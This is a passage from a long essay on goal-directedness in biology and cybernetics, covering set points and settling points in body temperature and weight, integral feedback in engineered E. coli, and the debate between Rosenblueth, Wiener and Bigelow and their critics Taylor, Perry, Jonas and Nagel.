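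Romanovsky's account has gained support but has not replaced the older one. *The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018) presents a "dynamic federation" of independent loops as a consensus concept. But *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat*, a 2020 review, still describes a thermostat with a set point in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. *Temperature modulates PVN pre-sympathetic neurones via transient receptor potential ion channels* (2023) calls the way the brain coordinates these responses "a longstanding and unresolved question". The absence of integral control seems better supported than the absence of a central controller, since the lasting rise in temperature during exercise is easy to measure.

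Some responses begin before any error occurs. People resting in a warm room began to sweat more within 1.5 seconds of starting to exercise, before any temperature sensor could have registered the extra heat. Mitchell and colleagues classify this as feedforward control, in which a cue about a coming disturbance triggers the response. They argue that feedback must check this control, because a body that acted only on cues could not detect an incorrect prediction.

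### Body weight

An average man in western Europe uses about 5,180 megajoules of energy a year and gains about half a kilogram. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, calculate that his intake exceeds his expenditure by only 0.27%, roughly the energy needed to walk 150 metres a day. Many people conclude from such figures that the body must contain a finely tuned controller of fat.

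A body with no stored target weight would also come close to balancing energy intake and expenditure over the years, so this balance does not show that the body stores a target. A heavier body uses more energy. Suppose each extra kilogram raises expenditure by 100 kilojoules a day. Someone who starts eating an extra 500 kilojoules a day will then gain weight until they are 5 kilograms heavier, when intake and expenditure match again. If they went back to their old diet, they would lose the 5 kilograms. Physiologists call the weight at which such a system comes to rest a settling point.

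The set-point model of body fat dates from 1953, when the physiologist Gordon Kennedy suggested that fat produces a signal which the brain compares with a target. Leptin, a hormone discovered in 1994, is a plausible candidate for this signal because it comes mainly from fat cells and acts on the brain. People who cannot make working leptin eat very large amounts and become very obese. After dieting or overfeeding, people also tend to return to roughly their original fatness. Speakman and colleagues report that they do so faster than a purely passive system would allow, because their energy expenditure changes to oppose the gain or loss.

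A fixed set point has trouble explaining why so many populations have become fatter since the 1980s, or why people gain weight after they marry or move from Asia to western countries. Defenders can reply that the set point itself has shifted. Speakman and colleagues object that if it responds to marriage and television, "then it is not a 'set' point". This objection goes slightly too far, because a thermostat still has a set point after somebody turns the dial. The evolutionary model in *Fatness and fitness* also predicts that animals should adjust their target reserves to current conditions. The problem is instead that researchers who infer the shift from the change in weight cannot then use the shift to explain that change. They need an independent way to find the set point.

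The psychologists David Wirtshafter and John Davis argued in 1977 that a set point was unnecessary to explain body weight. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, works out the mathematics of their alternative. In it, a constant stimulus to eat, of strength *s*, competes with feedback from body weight, of strength *h*, and weight settles at *s/h*. Tastier food raises *s* and a hormonal change might alter *h*, so the settling weight can move without a change in target. Geary adds that a set-point system with proportional control would not reach its set point under a constant challenge, and therefore questions using the term for the observed weight.

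Wirtshafter and Davis used their scheme to reinterpret experiments in which damage to one part of the hypothalamus made rats heavier. These rats keep the same weight as normal rats if the food is unappetising enough. A lower *s* would produce this result, whereas the higher set point that the rats appear to be defending does not readily explain it. However, obese patients have great difficulty keeping off the weight they lose, and Geary concedes that a change of set point would explain this more simply.

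Part of the disagreement is over terminology. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (2018) describes settling points as needing no feedback control, whereas Geary's settling point depends on negative feedback. He complains that errors on this point are frequent, citing Speakman and colleagues among others. *Models of body weight and fatness regulation* (2023) offers a way to combine the positions by placing set points and passive balance at opposite ends of a range of feedback gain. This is sensible because, by the formula d/(1 + K), weight hardly moves from the reference value when *K* is very large and moves almost as far as the disturbance would take it when *K* is close to zero. The review also discusses a model with two intervention points, in which the body resists change only above an upper limit or below a lower one.

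Researchers had no consensus model of human body weight in 2018, and the 2023 review still discusses several. The estimates of gain suggest that body weight is far from tightly controlled. *Energy homeostasis from Lavoisier to control theory* describes a model in which proportional feedback only partly compensates for a continuing loss of energy, and suggests that Cannon's idea of constancy may not fit body weight well.

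### Blood calcium and an engineered bacterium

Blood calcium is a better candidate for integral control. When a dairy cow gives birth and begins to produce milk, she starts losing large amounts of calcium from her blood, and the loss continues for as long as she is milked. Under proportional control her blood calcium would stay low, but in most cows it drops and then recovers. El-Samad, Goff and Khammash (2002), in *Calcium Homeostasis and Parturient Hypocalcemia*, argued that this recovery requires integral feedback and proposed hormones that could provide it. Low calcium makes the parathyroid glands release parathyroid hormone, which quickly frees calcium from bone. The hormone also increases production of the active form of vitamin D, which makes the gut absorb more calcium. In their model, active vitamin D builds up while calcium remains low, so its level represents the accumulated error.

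Their case is weaker than the experimental evidence for *E. coli* because it rests on a mathematical model and on what physiologists already knew about the hormones. The body also breaks down vitamin D, and an accumulated total that is slowly lost gives only an approximate return to the set point.

Biologists can avoid some of this uncertainty by building the controller themselves. Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, put one into living *E. coli*. It uses two proteins that bind and inactivate each other. Call their amounts *z₁* and *z₂*. The cell makes the first at a constant rate, *μ*, and it increases production of the protein that the researchers want to control, whose amount is *x*. The cell makes the second at a rate proportional to *x*, which is *θx*. Each binding removes one molecule of each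 kind, so binding does not affect the difference between their amounts, which changes as follows:

d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = μ − θx

The difference stops changing only when *x* = *μ*/*θ*. If the cell makes 10 molecules of the first protein a minute (*μ* = 10) and *θ* is 0.1 per minute, the controlled protein settles at 100 molecules. If something starts destroying the controlled protein, *x* falls and the cell makes less of the second protein. This leaves more of the first protein, which raises production of the controlled protein until *x* is back at 100. Aoki and colleagues tested this by adding an enzyme that breaks down the controlled protein. The level of the controlled protein stayed nearly constant in cells with the feedback loop and fell in cells without it.

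Growth makes the result less exact because a growing cell dilutes both proteins. If the difference between them is 50 molecules and dilution removes 2% of it each minute, the loss is one molecule a minute. The controlled protein then settles at 90 instead of 100.

As in the Barkai–Leibler scheme, the set point is a ratio of two rates, so anyone who knew the rates could calculate it before watching the cell. The researchers could also move it by adding chemicals that change the rates. This is awkward for *The Things We Do*, which holds that operators set the reference levels of machines from outside, while those of organisms come from within and usually can't be manipulated directly. That may be true of a driver choosing a speed, but the experimenters who gave *E. coli* extra CheR also moved its set point, in a pathway that nobody had designed.

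### Does a controller contain a model?

If the integral controller in the incubator holds a correction of 3 degrees, someone could work out from that value how cold the room is. This is one reason people say that a good controller contains a model of what disturbs it. The best-known result is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976 for linear systems. Roughly, if a feedback controller is to cancel a class of disturbances completely, and keep doing so when the controlled system's properties change slightly, its dynamics must include a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances. Cancelling a constant disturbance requires a part that can hold a constant value, such as an integrator, and cancelling one that rises and falls every 24 hours requires a part that can oscillate with that period.

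Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, spell out the assumptions of a more abstract version. The environment must run by itself, unaffected by the controller. The controller must succeed, meaning that the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there. Once the system is in that set, the controller must run without reacting to what it controls. From these assumptions they prove that the controller models the entire system, including itself. To prove that it models the environment alone, they must also assume that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. They consider this assumption strong and hard to justify in practice.

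In this proof, "model" means only that each state of the larger system can be assigned to a state of the controller, and that this assignment continues to hold over time. Baltieri and colleagues stress that the assignment is part of a designer's or theorist's description and need not correspond to a separate mechanism inside the controller. The definition is easy to satisfy. Even a controller that settles into one unchanging state counts as a model, because every state of the world can be assigned to that state.

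They then show that one can also read such a controller as a Bayesian reasoner, a system that updates its beliefs on evidence. Each controller state stands for a belief, meaning the set of world states that go with it. A correction of 3 degrees might stand for "either the room is cold or the door is ajar". As the controller changes state, these beliefs change consistently. But the reasoner ignores its observations, its beliefs never overlap, and the same system may have many other Bayesian interpretations. The result shows that the Bayesian reading is consistent, but it doesn't show that an incubator believes anything about the room.

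In an adapted *E. coli*, the methylation of the receptors tracks a constant concentration of attractant, so in this thin sense it models the concentration. This does not imply that the cell has a model of where the food is. The principle implies even less about mammalian temperature regulation, because it concerns controllers that reach their target and then stop reacting. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a panting animal has to keep reacting to its raised temperature for as long as the heat lasts.

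### What "the body aims at 37 °C" can mean

For the engineered bacterium, "it aims at 100 molecules" can mean that the controlled protein returns to 100 after a disturbance and that two known rates fix this value. The same reading would also apply to calcium if El-Samad and colleagues are right. However, it includes no standard for which value is correct. If a mutation halved *θ*, the cell would hold the protein at 200 just as reliably. The researchers could call that a malfunction because they wanted 100, but the equation gives no basis for that judgement.

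Some bodies seem to resist moving away from their present weight, perhaps weakly and perhaps only outside a certain range. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that "the body aims at 70 kilograms."

Body temperature falls somewhere between these cases. "The body aims at 37 °C" can be a claim about which way the body's responses push. It cannot mean that temperature always returns to 37 °C, and it probably does not mean that the brain stores that number. A runner and a patient whose fever is rising may both have a temperature of 38.5 °C, but the runner sweats, while the patient shivers and feels cold. To say that the runner's body aims at something near 37 °C and the patient's at something higher is to predict what each will do next. This prediction requires the body's separate responses to push towards roughly the same temperature, but it does not require a central thermostat.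 In Romanovsky's animals with toxic shock, the responses no longer pushed towards the same temperature, so there was no single temperature the body was aiming at.

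## The 1943 cybernetic definition of purpose and Richard Taylor's objections

If "the body aims at 37 °C" is only a prediction of what a body will do when its temperature changes, then a thermostat aims at 20 °C in the same sense. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow accepted this consequence in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), where they defined purpose by what an object does, whatever it is made of. Their essay became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

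Norbert Wiener was a mathematician, Julian Bigelow was an engineer, and Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist who had worked with Walter Cannon. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing a gap between a present state and an intended one. Nahas (2025) reports in *Organisms as Agents* that in 1944 Wiener and two colleagues suggested calling their circle "The Teleological Society". He estimates that the essay is now the most cited modern work on teleology.

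### From behaviour to purpose

The essay begins by setting aside whatever is inside the object. The authors' "behavioristic" method examines an object's output, meaning the changes it makes in its surroundings, and how that output depends on input, meaning the outside events that change the object. They contrast it with a "functional" method, which studies structure and internal organisation. (This has nothing to do with function as what a part is for.) Behaviour is then any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. They admit that this is too broad to be useful, so they divide it:

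| Question about the behaviour | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its output? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| May one interpret it as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: carrying a glass of water to the mouth | Random: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal modify it while it is under way? | Feedback, or "teleological": a target-seeking torpedo | Non-feedback: a striking snake |
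| Does the object extrapolate the goal's path? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

Each row divides only the "yes" class from the row above. Most of the later argument is about the division between purposeful and random behaviour. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For example, the glass ends up at the mouth.

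Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that only some machines are purposeful. Designers make a roulette wheel so that its behaviour has no direction. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any specific final condition. A person can aim a gun or fire it at random, so reaching a target is not part of how a gun works. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues call machines such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically" purposeful.

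The torpedo uses negative feedback. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines this as control by a margin of error, which is how far the object is from its goal at a given moment. Signals from the goal restrict outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. A snake striking at a frog probably doesn't use such feedback, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles.

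Feedback can also ruin a movement. Suppose that a machine steers towards a light and makes each correction 2.5 times as large as its error. If it starts one metre too far to the left, it will next be 1.5 metres too far to the right, then 2.25 metres to the left, then almost 3.4 metres to the right. With corrections half the size of the error, it would be off by 0.5 metres, then 0.25, and would soon be on target. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes similar growing swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This is probably the best example of the approach's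 value, since it used a known fault in machines to form a hypothesis about the brain.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then rank predictive behaviour by how much the object has to foresee. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must foresee two paths, the target's and the stone's. They think humans may differ from other mammals partly in being able to make higher-order predictions.

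### Why the authors kept the word "purpose"

Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that scientists in 1943 distrusted the word "purpose", but they kept it, partly because of how voluntary action works. When people decide to drink, they choose to bring the glass to the mouth, but they do not choose which muscles to contract or in what order. They called the purpose of such an act "a physiological fact" rather than an arbitrary interpretation. They thought this explained why physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement from stimulating the motor regions of the brain, since the electrode activates the output pathways without activating a purpose.

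"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also gives a historical reason for redefining teleology as purpose controlled by feedback. Teleology had been discredited chiefly because people took it to require causes that come after their effects, and when scientists rejected such causes they rejected purpose too. Under the new definition, a torpedo's behaviour can be both teleological and fully deterministic, because its course depends only on signals that have already reached it.

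They go further and write that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality, initial or final", which is an odd claim to make about machines such as torpedoes. *The Engineering of Purpose*, another chapter of *The Things We Do*, gives the essay a more ordinary reading, in which present causes have present effects but act in a circle. Nahas points out that the remark covers all purposeful behaviour, including the kind without feedback, where there may be no circle. He thinks it more likely means that "cause" belongs to the functional method and "purpose" to the behavioristic one, so that calling a goal a backward cause confuses two ways of studying the same object. That reading fits the essay's closing sentence, and it implies that naming a goal does not identify a cause.

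### Strains in the definition

The phrase "may be interpreted" is hard to reconcile with "intrinsically purposeful". If behaviour counts as purposeful whenever somebody can interpret it that way, its purposefulness depends partly on the interpreter, whereas a torpedo that is purposeful in itself would remain so with no interpreter. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow concede that their definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but say that the concept is still useful. They could have treated interpretation merely as evidence for a fact about the object, but the only such fact they cite at this point is voluntary choice, which torpedoes do not make.

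Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", although they list a class of purposeful behaviour without it. Nahas thinks they use "feedback" in two ways. On this reading, every purposeful act needs a signal from the goal to start it, but only teleological behaviour continues to respond to such signals. This would explain their example of the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes. But a signal that only starts a movement corrects no error, so it is not negative feedback as the paper defines it. The reading also fails to explain their other example, a machine that someone has set to hit a lamp, because the machine is insensitive to light and never receives a signal from the lamp.

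The method of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" causes more trouble, because it leaves out internal structure, yet feedback seems to consist of parts affecting one another. Nahas replies that the paper defines feedback by externally observable inputs and outputs. This partly works, since an experimenter could jerk the frog aside once the strike had begun and see whether the snake's head followed. But the paper argues instead from the retina, the nervous system and the time that impulses take, which all belong to the study of internal structure it had set aside.

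Observation from outside also could not show which of two possible feedback arrangements makes *E. coli* cells recover their usual tumbling frequency. Alon and colleagues had to alter the CheB protein to get evidence on that.

### Two goals for *E. coli*

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow do not discuss *E. coli*, but their amoeba is a similar case. A swimming bacterium supplies the energy for its own movement, so its behaviour is active. It tends to end up near the source of an attractant, which is a definite spatial relation to another object, so one may interpret the behaviour as purposeful. Molecules from the source keep altering its tumbling on the way, so there is feedback. They thought that an object must distinguish a time axis and at least one spatial axis to make predictions. The bacterium compares concentrations over time but does not register the direction of the source, so its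 behaviour is non-predictive. On this reading, its goal is to be near the food.

But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines feedback by a margin of error, and nothing in the cell corresponds to its distance from the food. The loop that runs through the environment has no set point. Two cells at very different distances from the food will behave alike if they meet the same relative changes in concentration.

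The loop inside the cell fits the definition much better, because methylation responds to an error in receptor activity. If the goal is the state in which that error is zero, the cell's goal is a certain level of receptor activity, one third in the earlier example, and the tumbling frequency that goes with it.

Few biologists would call keeping a third of the receptors active the goal of chemotaxis. It also fits poorly with the account of a goal in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", because that activity does not put the cell in any particular relation to an outside object. The paper's definition of feedback makes the steady activity the goal, even though its definition of a goal picks out the food. The two goals also conflict, since methylation acts to cancel the signal that prolongs runs toward the food.

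Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could reply that an investigator first has to choose an object, since their method starts from any object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings". If the object is the whole cell, its surroundings include the food, but if it is only the receptors and CheA, the surroundings include CheR and CheB, and the final condition is a balance with those two enzymes. This removes the inconsistency but makes the goal depend on where the investigator draws the boundary.

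### The exchange of 1950

Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) brought the essay to wider attention. Wiener recalled there that he and Rosenblueth had seen the essay as a programme for a large body of experimental work. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, said in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that he was examining the essay because of the new movement's influence. He is a different person from Charles Taylor, who wrote about the explanation of behaviour in 1964.

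Richard Taylor noted that if behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a perfectly static object "behaves" whenever things move around it, as a boulder does when a lorry drives past. He also complained that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" never defines "correlation", though its account of a goal depends on the term. He took the word to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship, which is a very weak requirement. He objected to the idea that a system reaches a "final condition", and he doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

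Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same journal that year, without Bigelow. They protested that Taylor had objected to nearly everything in the essay, and rebuked him for not saying what he took purpose to be. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a human driver, steered it.

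They also changed their classification. In 1943 they had held that only active behaviour could be purposeful, and had used roulette as their model of purposelessness. According to Nahas, their reply allowed for passive purposeful behaviour and gave as examples a compass and a roulette wheel weighted with a little lead.

In his rejoinder, Richard Taylor accepted the rebuke but denied that having no account of his own had weakened his criticisms. He then proposed one in which purposive behaviour depends on the agent's beliefs and desires. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor credited the idea to Ducasse's 1926 article *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, in which Ducasse defended teleological explanation but complained that others distinguished it from mechanism too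 loosely.

Richard Taylor also remarked that people do not have to infer their own purposes by watching their behaviour. This is close to the central disagreement. Rosenblueth and Wiener treat purpose as something an observer reads off from behaviour, whereas for Taylor the observer infers something the agent already has. The 1943 essay started from voluntary action, where Taylor's account is strongest, and then moved on to torpedoes.

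The car example supports Rosenblueth and Wiener less than it seems to. If the man hid behind a wall and a friend pushed out a dummy in the same coat, both cars would swerve towards the dummy. We would say that the human driver made a mistake, because he wanted to hit the man and believed the dummy was him. We could say that the mechanical car made a mistake too, or that its goal had always been to hit anything of that shape, in which case it made no mistake. Its path fits both descriptions. If we prefer to say the car made a mistake, we are probably thinking of what the builder wanted.

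Rosenblueth and Wiener could fairly answer that observers cannot see the human driver's desires either. But observers could ask him, or watch what he does when he gets out and finds the dummy. With the mechanical car, they would have to open the bonnet, and the behavioristic method excludes looking inside.

### Does the criterion cover almost anything?

Richard Taylor objected that the criterion lets in almost anything, and his objection succeeds against the definition of purposeful behaviour. A clock whose spring runs down reaches a final condition when it stops, and an alarm clock that rings at seven reaches a definite correlation in time with another event. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" excludes clocks because their movement does not "strive" towards anything, but the paper's aim was to define striving. Taylor cited the philosopher C. A. Mace, who had argued in 1935 that one could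 plausibly choose any state that results from a process as its goal.

Taylor also pointed out that Ralph Barton Perry had examined virtually the same thesis more than thirty years earlier, with some of the same machines as examples. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* discussed the thermostat and the steam-engine governor in 1917. As a graduate student at Harvard, Wiener had known Perry, so the similarity may not be a coincidence.

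Perry first rules out mere tendencies as examples of purpose. When a sliding body slows down and stops, people say that it tends to rest. Rest plays no special part in determining the earlier motion, but people single it out because it strikes them as different from motion. One could just as well say that the body moved for the sake of any of its later, slower moments. The same goes for cooling water that turns to ice.

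Regulation is different, in Perry's view, because the system acts to offset a disturbance. He writes this as E + R = C, where E is the action of the environment, R is the system's response and C is a constant result. If a cold night would cool a house by five degrees, the heating adds five, and if a milder night would cool it by two, the heating adds two. A candle flame also returns to its old shape after a gust of wind, but it does nothing to counteract the gust. It recovers because the gust has stopped and the original causes operate as before.

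Much of what the 1943 paper called teleological still counts as such under Perry's distinction. A rundown clock and a rolling stone fail his test, but a thermostat passes, and so does a bacterium that returns to its usual tumbling frequency while the aspartate is still present. A toilet cistern also passes, and *The Engineering of Purpose* uses one as its main illustration of feedback. Anyone who finds it absurd that a cistern has a goal will still think the definition too broad. Rosenblueth and Wiener would have accepted the cistern, so the example is unlikely to persuade either side.

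The compass is a more damaging example. A needle pushed aside swings back when released, much as the flame recovers after the gust. It also resists the push, but so does any spring. Perry's further condition, that the system holds a reserve of energy which the disturbance releases, can exclude such things. The 1943 rule that purposeful behaviour must be active had a similar effect. Rosenblueth and Wiener made Richard Taylor's charge easier to make when they gave up that rule.

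Perry did not think that regulation amounted to purpose. On his view, a thermostat responds because of the stimulus, according to a fixed rule, and the constant temperature is just the outcome. To say that the response occurs *because of* the result, one would have to show that it occurs when it would have that result and not otherwise. He thought it would not be nonsense to call the set temperature "good" for the heating system, but he wanted to reserve such terms for something narrower. His own provisional definition, in which an agent's expectation determines the action, is close to Richard Taylor's.

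By either standard, a bacterium probably has no purposes. CheR adds methyl groups whether or not this will restore activity, and there is no evidence that the cell expects anything. But Taylor's broad sense of "belief" makes this conclusion harder to defend. If a man can believe in a chair he has never thought about, it is unclear why a bacterium can't believe, in the same sense, that conditions ahead are improving. Presumably the difference is that the man can also have ordinary beliefs. In that case, the account makes purpose depend on having a mind, and anyone who thinks mindless organisms have goals will reject it for that reason.

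### Human purposes and the goals of machines

Richard Taylor also objected that people identify a machine's goal by slipping in their own purposes, which is about half right. A thermostat regularly produces several results. It uses fuel, makes a switch click and keeps a room near 20 °C, and an observer who knew nothing of human comfort might wonder why the temperature should be the goal. But if someone opens a window, feedback changes the fuel use and the clicking as much as needed to keep the temperature about the same, and the observer could discover this without knowing what the owner wanted.

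The owner becomes relevant when something goes wrong. Suppose the thermostat has a bad sensor and holds the room at 25 °C with the dial at 20. By the feedback criterion, its goal is now 25 °C, and it is achieving that goal. We can call it faulty only by referring to the dial, and the dial setting means 20 °C only because people made it so. The engineered bacterium raised the same problem, since a mutation could move its set point too. Feedback can show which variable a system controls and at what value, but not whether that value is right.

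It also helps much less with the original definition of purposeful behaviour, which requires a final condition but does not include controlled variables. Without feedback, nothing singles out one result from the rest. A machine set to hit a lamp has that goal only because of the person who set it.

### Identifying feedback

The defence of the 1943 definition now rests on negative feedback, a concept the critics mostly did not challenge. In *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, Wimsatt (1970) observed that the critics attacked the 1943 paper's "black box" assumptions and its use of the word "teleological", while both sides accepted feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. He wrote that the concept had not yet received the critical attention it deserved.

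It is hard to say which systems have feedback without making some choices first, as a cup of coffee cooling in a room shows. Its temperature, *T*, roughly obeys

dT/dt = k(T_room − T)

where *k* depends on the cup. The expression in brackets looks exactly like an error, with room temperature as the set point. If *k* is 0.05 per minute, coffee at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C cools by 3 degrees per minute at first and more slowly as the gap closes. Iced coffee warms up by the same rule. The equation alone would allow us to say that coffee aims at room temperature.

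Most people would reply that in a real controller one part detects the error and another acts on it. Applying this distinction requires deciding what counts as a separate part and which effects count as signals. This is fairly easy in *E. coli*, because researchers can alter receptor activity, CheB and the methyl groups one at a time. It is difficult for body weight, where researchers who agree about the calories still disagree about whether a settling point involves feedback.

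"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defined feedback by the margin of error "with reference to a relatively specific goal". Richard Taylor suggested that the same idea could be put by saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. His version is not quite equivalent, because it leaves out the goal. One can therefore apply it without knowing what a system is for, but it is so broad that it may well cover a cup of coffee, whose cooling reduces the rate at which it cools. The paper's definition is narrower, but an investigator must already know the goal to apply it, and so cannot use feedback to discover the goal. Taylor came across this problem but did not make much of it.

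An investigator can take a middle course by disturbing a system in many ways, seeing which variable it holds steady, and tracing which parts keep that variable steady. Yi and colleagues come close to this in their analysis of *E. coli*, because they identify both the variable and the molecules that store the accumulated error. This approach treats feedback as a fact about the mechanism, so it gives up the 1943 aim of studying purpose without looking inside the system.

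### Ends of its own

In the early 1950s the philosopher Hans Jonas raised an objection that would stand even if everyone agreed on what feedback is. He argued that a feedback device has no ends of its own. When a torpedo steers towards a ship, the goal of sinking the ship belongs to the navy.

Nahas thinks the criticisms made by Jonas, Georges Canguilhem and Gilbert Simondon converge. In their view, cybernetics left out the agent, the individual who has the goals and benefits when they are achieved. Nahas adds that an artefact such as a knife gets its purpose from the people who make and use it. If every purpose came from someone else in this way, nobody would have a purpose to give, so some purposes must have another source.

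That argument seems sound, but "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" avoids it by calling the torpedo intrinsically purposeful because of how it behaves. A torpedo that assembled itself by chance would steer in the same way. Perry had made this point about heating systems in 1917, when he wrote that their human origin was accidental to how they worked and that they might have arisen in nature. Nahas replies that the paper keeps the word "intrinsic" but changes its meaning. He is right that the word no longer implies anyone with a stake in the outcome, since if the accidental torpedo missed, neither it nor anybody else would be worse off.

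So Jonas's objection concerns what success and failure amount to, not the direction of the behaviour. This matters for *E. coli*, where there is a real case of what Perry imagined. The controller that researchers built into *E. coli* follows the same kind of equation as the cell's own methylation loop. The researchers can say what their controller is for, because they wanted 100 molecules of a protein, but nobody wanted a particular level of receptor activity. If the methylation loop has an end, that end must come from something other than a designer, and we can't tell what from the equation, since it is the same kind in both cases. Unlike the torpedo, a bacterium that fails to find food for long enough stops growing and may die, and Jonas's objection makes this difference relevant.

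## The view that goal-directedness is a measurable pattern of behaviour

The 1943 definition tied purpose to feedback, but in the following decades several writers looked instead at the course that behaviour takes. According to Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020), Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be flexible, changing its behaviour in relation to its target so as to attain it. In 1953 R. B. Braithwaite suggested that a goal-directed system is distinguished by moving towards its goal in a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel developed the idea in a 1961 book and 1977 lectures.

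On this view, goal-directed behaviour has two signs, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after a disturbance. A homing torpedo persists if it veers off to follow a noisy pod of whales and then turns back towards the ship. Plasticity is the ability to reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes. The torpedo can reach the ship whether it starts to the south or to the west. A thrown ball has neither, because if a gust blows it aside, it lands somewhere else.

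One advantage of this view is that anyone can test for these signs by disturbing a system and watching what it does, without supposing that the system has a mind or that the future acts on the present. Another is that it gives a simple answer to the worry that a known mechanism leaves no room for goals. Learning what CheB does in *E. coli* doesn't stop the cell from recovering its tumbling frequency, just as learning why glass lets light through doesn't make it opaque. The mechanism explains how the system comes to be persistent and plastic. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports that Nagel thought such explanations could have the same structure as explanations in physics.

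Nagel also thought that people judge goals by behaviour, and he used this against Mayr's proposal that a goal-directed process is one controlled by an internal program. We attribute goals to animals without seeing a program, and the knee jerk is presumably controlled by a program but doesn't persist towards anything. Okasha doesn't accept the program view, but he doesn't accept this argument against it either, because how we recognise something may differ from what makes it what it is. People recognised gold by its colour long before anyone knew about atomic nuclei. Persistence and plasticity might likewise be good evidence of goal-directedness without being what makes something goal-directed.

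In 1961 Nagel himself was less sure that the property was objective. In a passage that Suppes quotes, he noted that people had stopped calling some systems teleological once they understood the physics better. Before Newton, many thought that falling stones and rising smoke were heading for their natural places. Nagel concluded that it was at least an open question whether the line between goal-directed systems and others "invariably has an identifiable objective basis".

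The falling stone is a problem for the pattern view because its behaviour didn't change when physicists stopped treating it as goal-directed. It reaches the ground from any height, and it keeps falling if something knocks it sideways. Excluding it requires a further condition.

### Water in the blood and a marble in a bowl

Nagel's standard example was the water content of the blood, which stays at about 90%. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes a version in which the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. After an animal drinks, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release less. After it sweats, the kidneys remove water more slowly and the muscles release more. The system is plastic because the level can return to 90% from above or below, and persistent because the system compensates, within limits, for whatever moves the level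 away.

A marble in a bowl also seems to fit the pattern of goal-directed behaviour. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it comes back if someone nudges it. Nagel didn't want to call the marble goal-directed, since the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and would be superfluous.

He therefore required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. If a 10-gram marble is resting against your finger where the bowl slopes at 10 degrees, gravity pulls it back along the surface with a force of about 0.017 newtons. Where the slope is 20 degrees, the force is about 0.034 newtons. The marble's position determines the force. By contrast, when the water content of the blood is 92%, the kidneys could be removing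 water quickly, slowly or, if they have failed, not at all. They normally speed up because of the way the body is organised.

Nagel meant that the variables are independent when we ignore how the system's parts are organised. In a healthy body they do depend on each other, since the kidneys work properly only if their activity follows the water content. Nagel explained the distinction with the governor of a steam engine, in which two weighted arms swing outward as the engine speeds up and reduce the steam supply. When the governor is not attached to the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. No law of nature links the two, so the link must come from how someone has put the parts together. *E. coli* would pass the test too, since it fully recovers its tumbling frequency only with CheR and CheB in working order.

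Bedau replies that we can take the bowl apart too. If someone shatters it or slices off its sides, the marble can be far from the centre with nothing pushing it back. This reply is hard to rebut, because gravity alone does not send marbles to the middle of a table. The marble's return also depends on how the parts are arranged.

Bedau tries several other ways to repair the condition. Requiring at least two independent variables admits a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes that pendulum but admits one with a steel bob above a magnet. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to its water content and not to one another. Requiring an indirect causal connection is not enough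 either. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and this pendulum seems no closer to having a goal.

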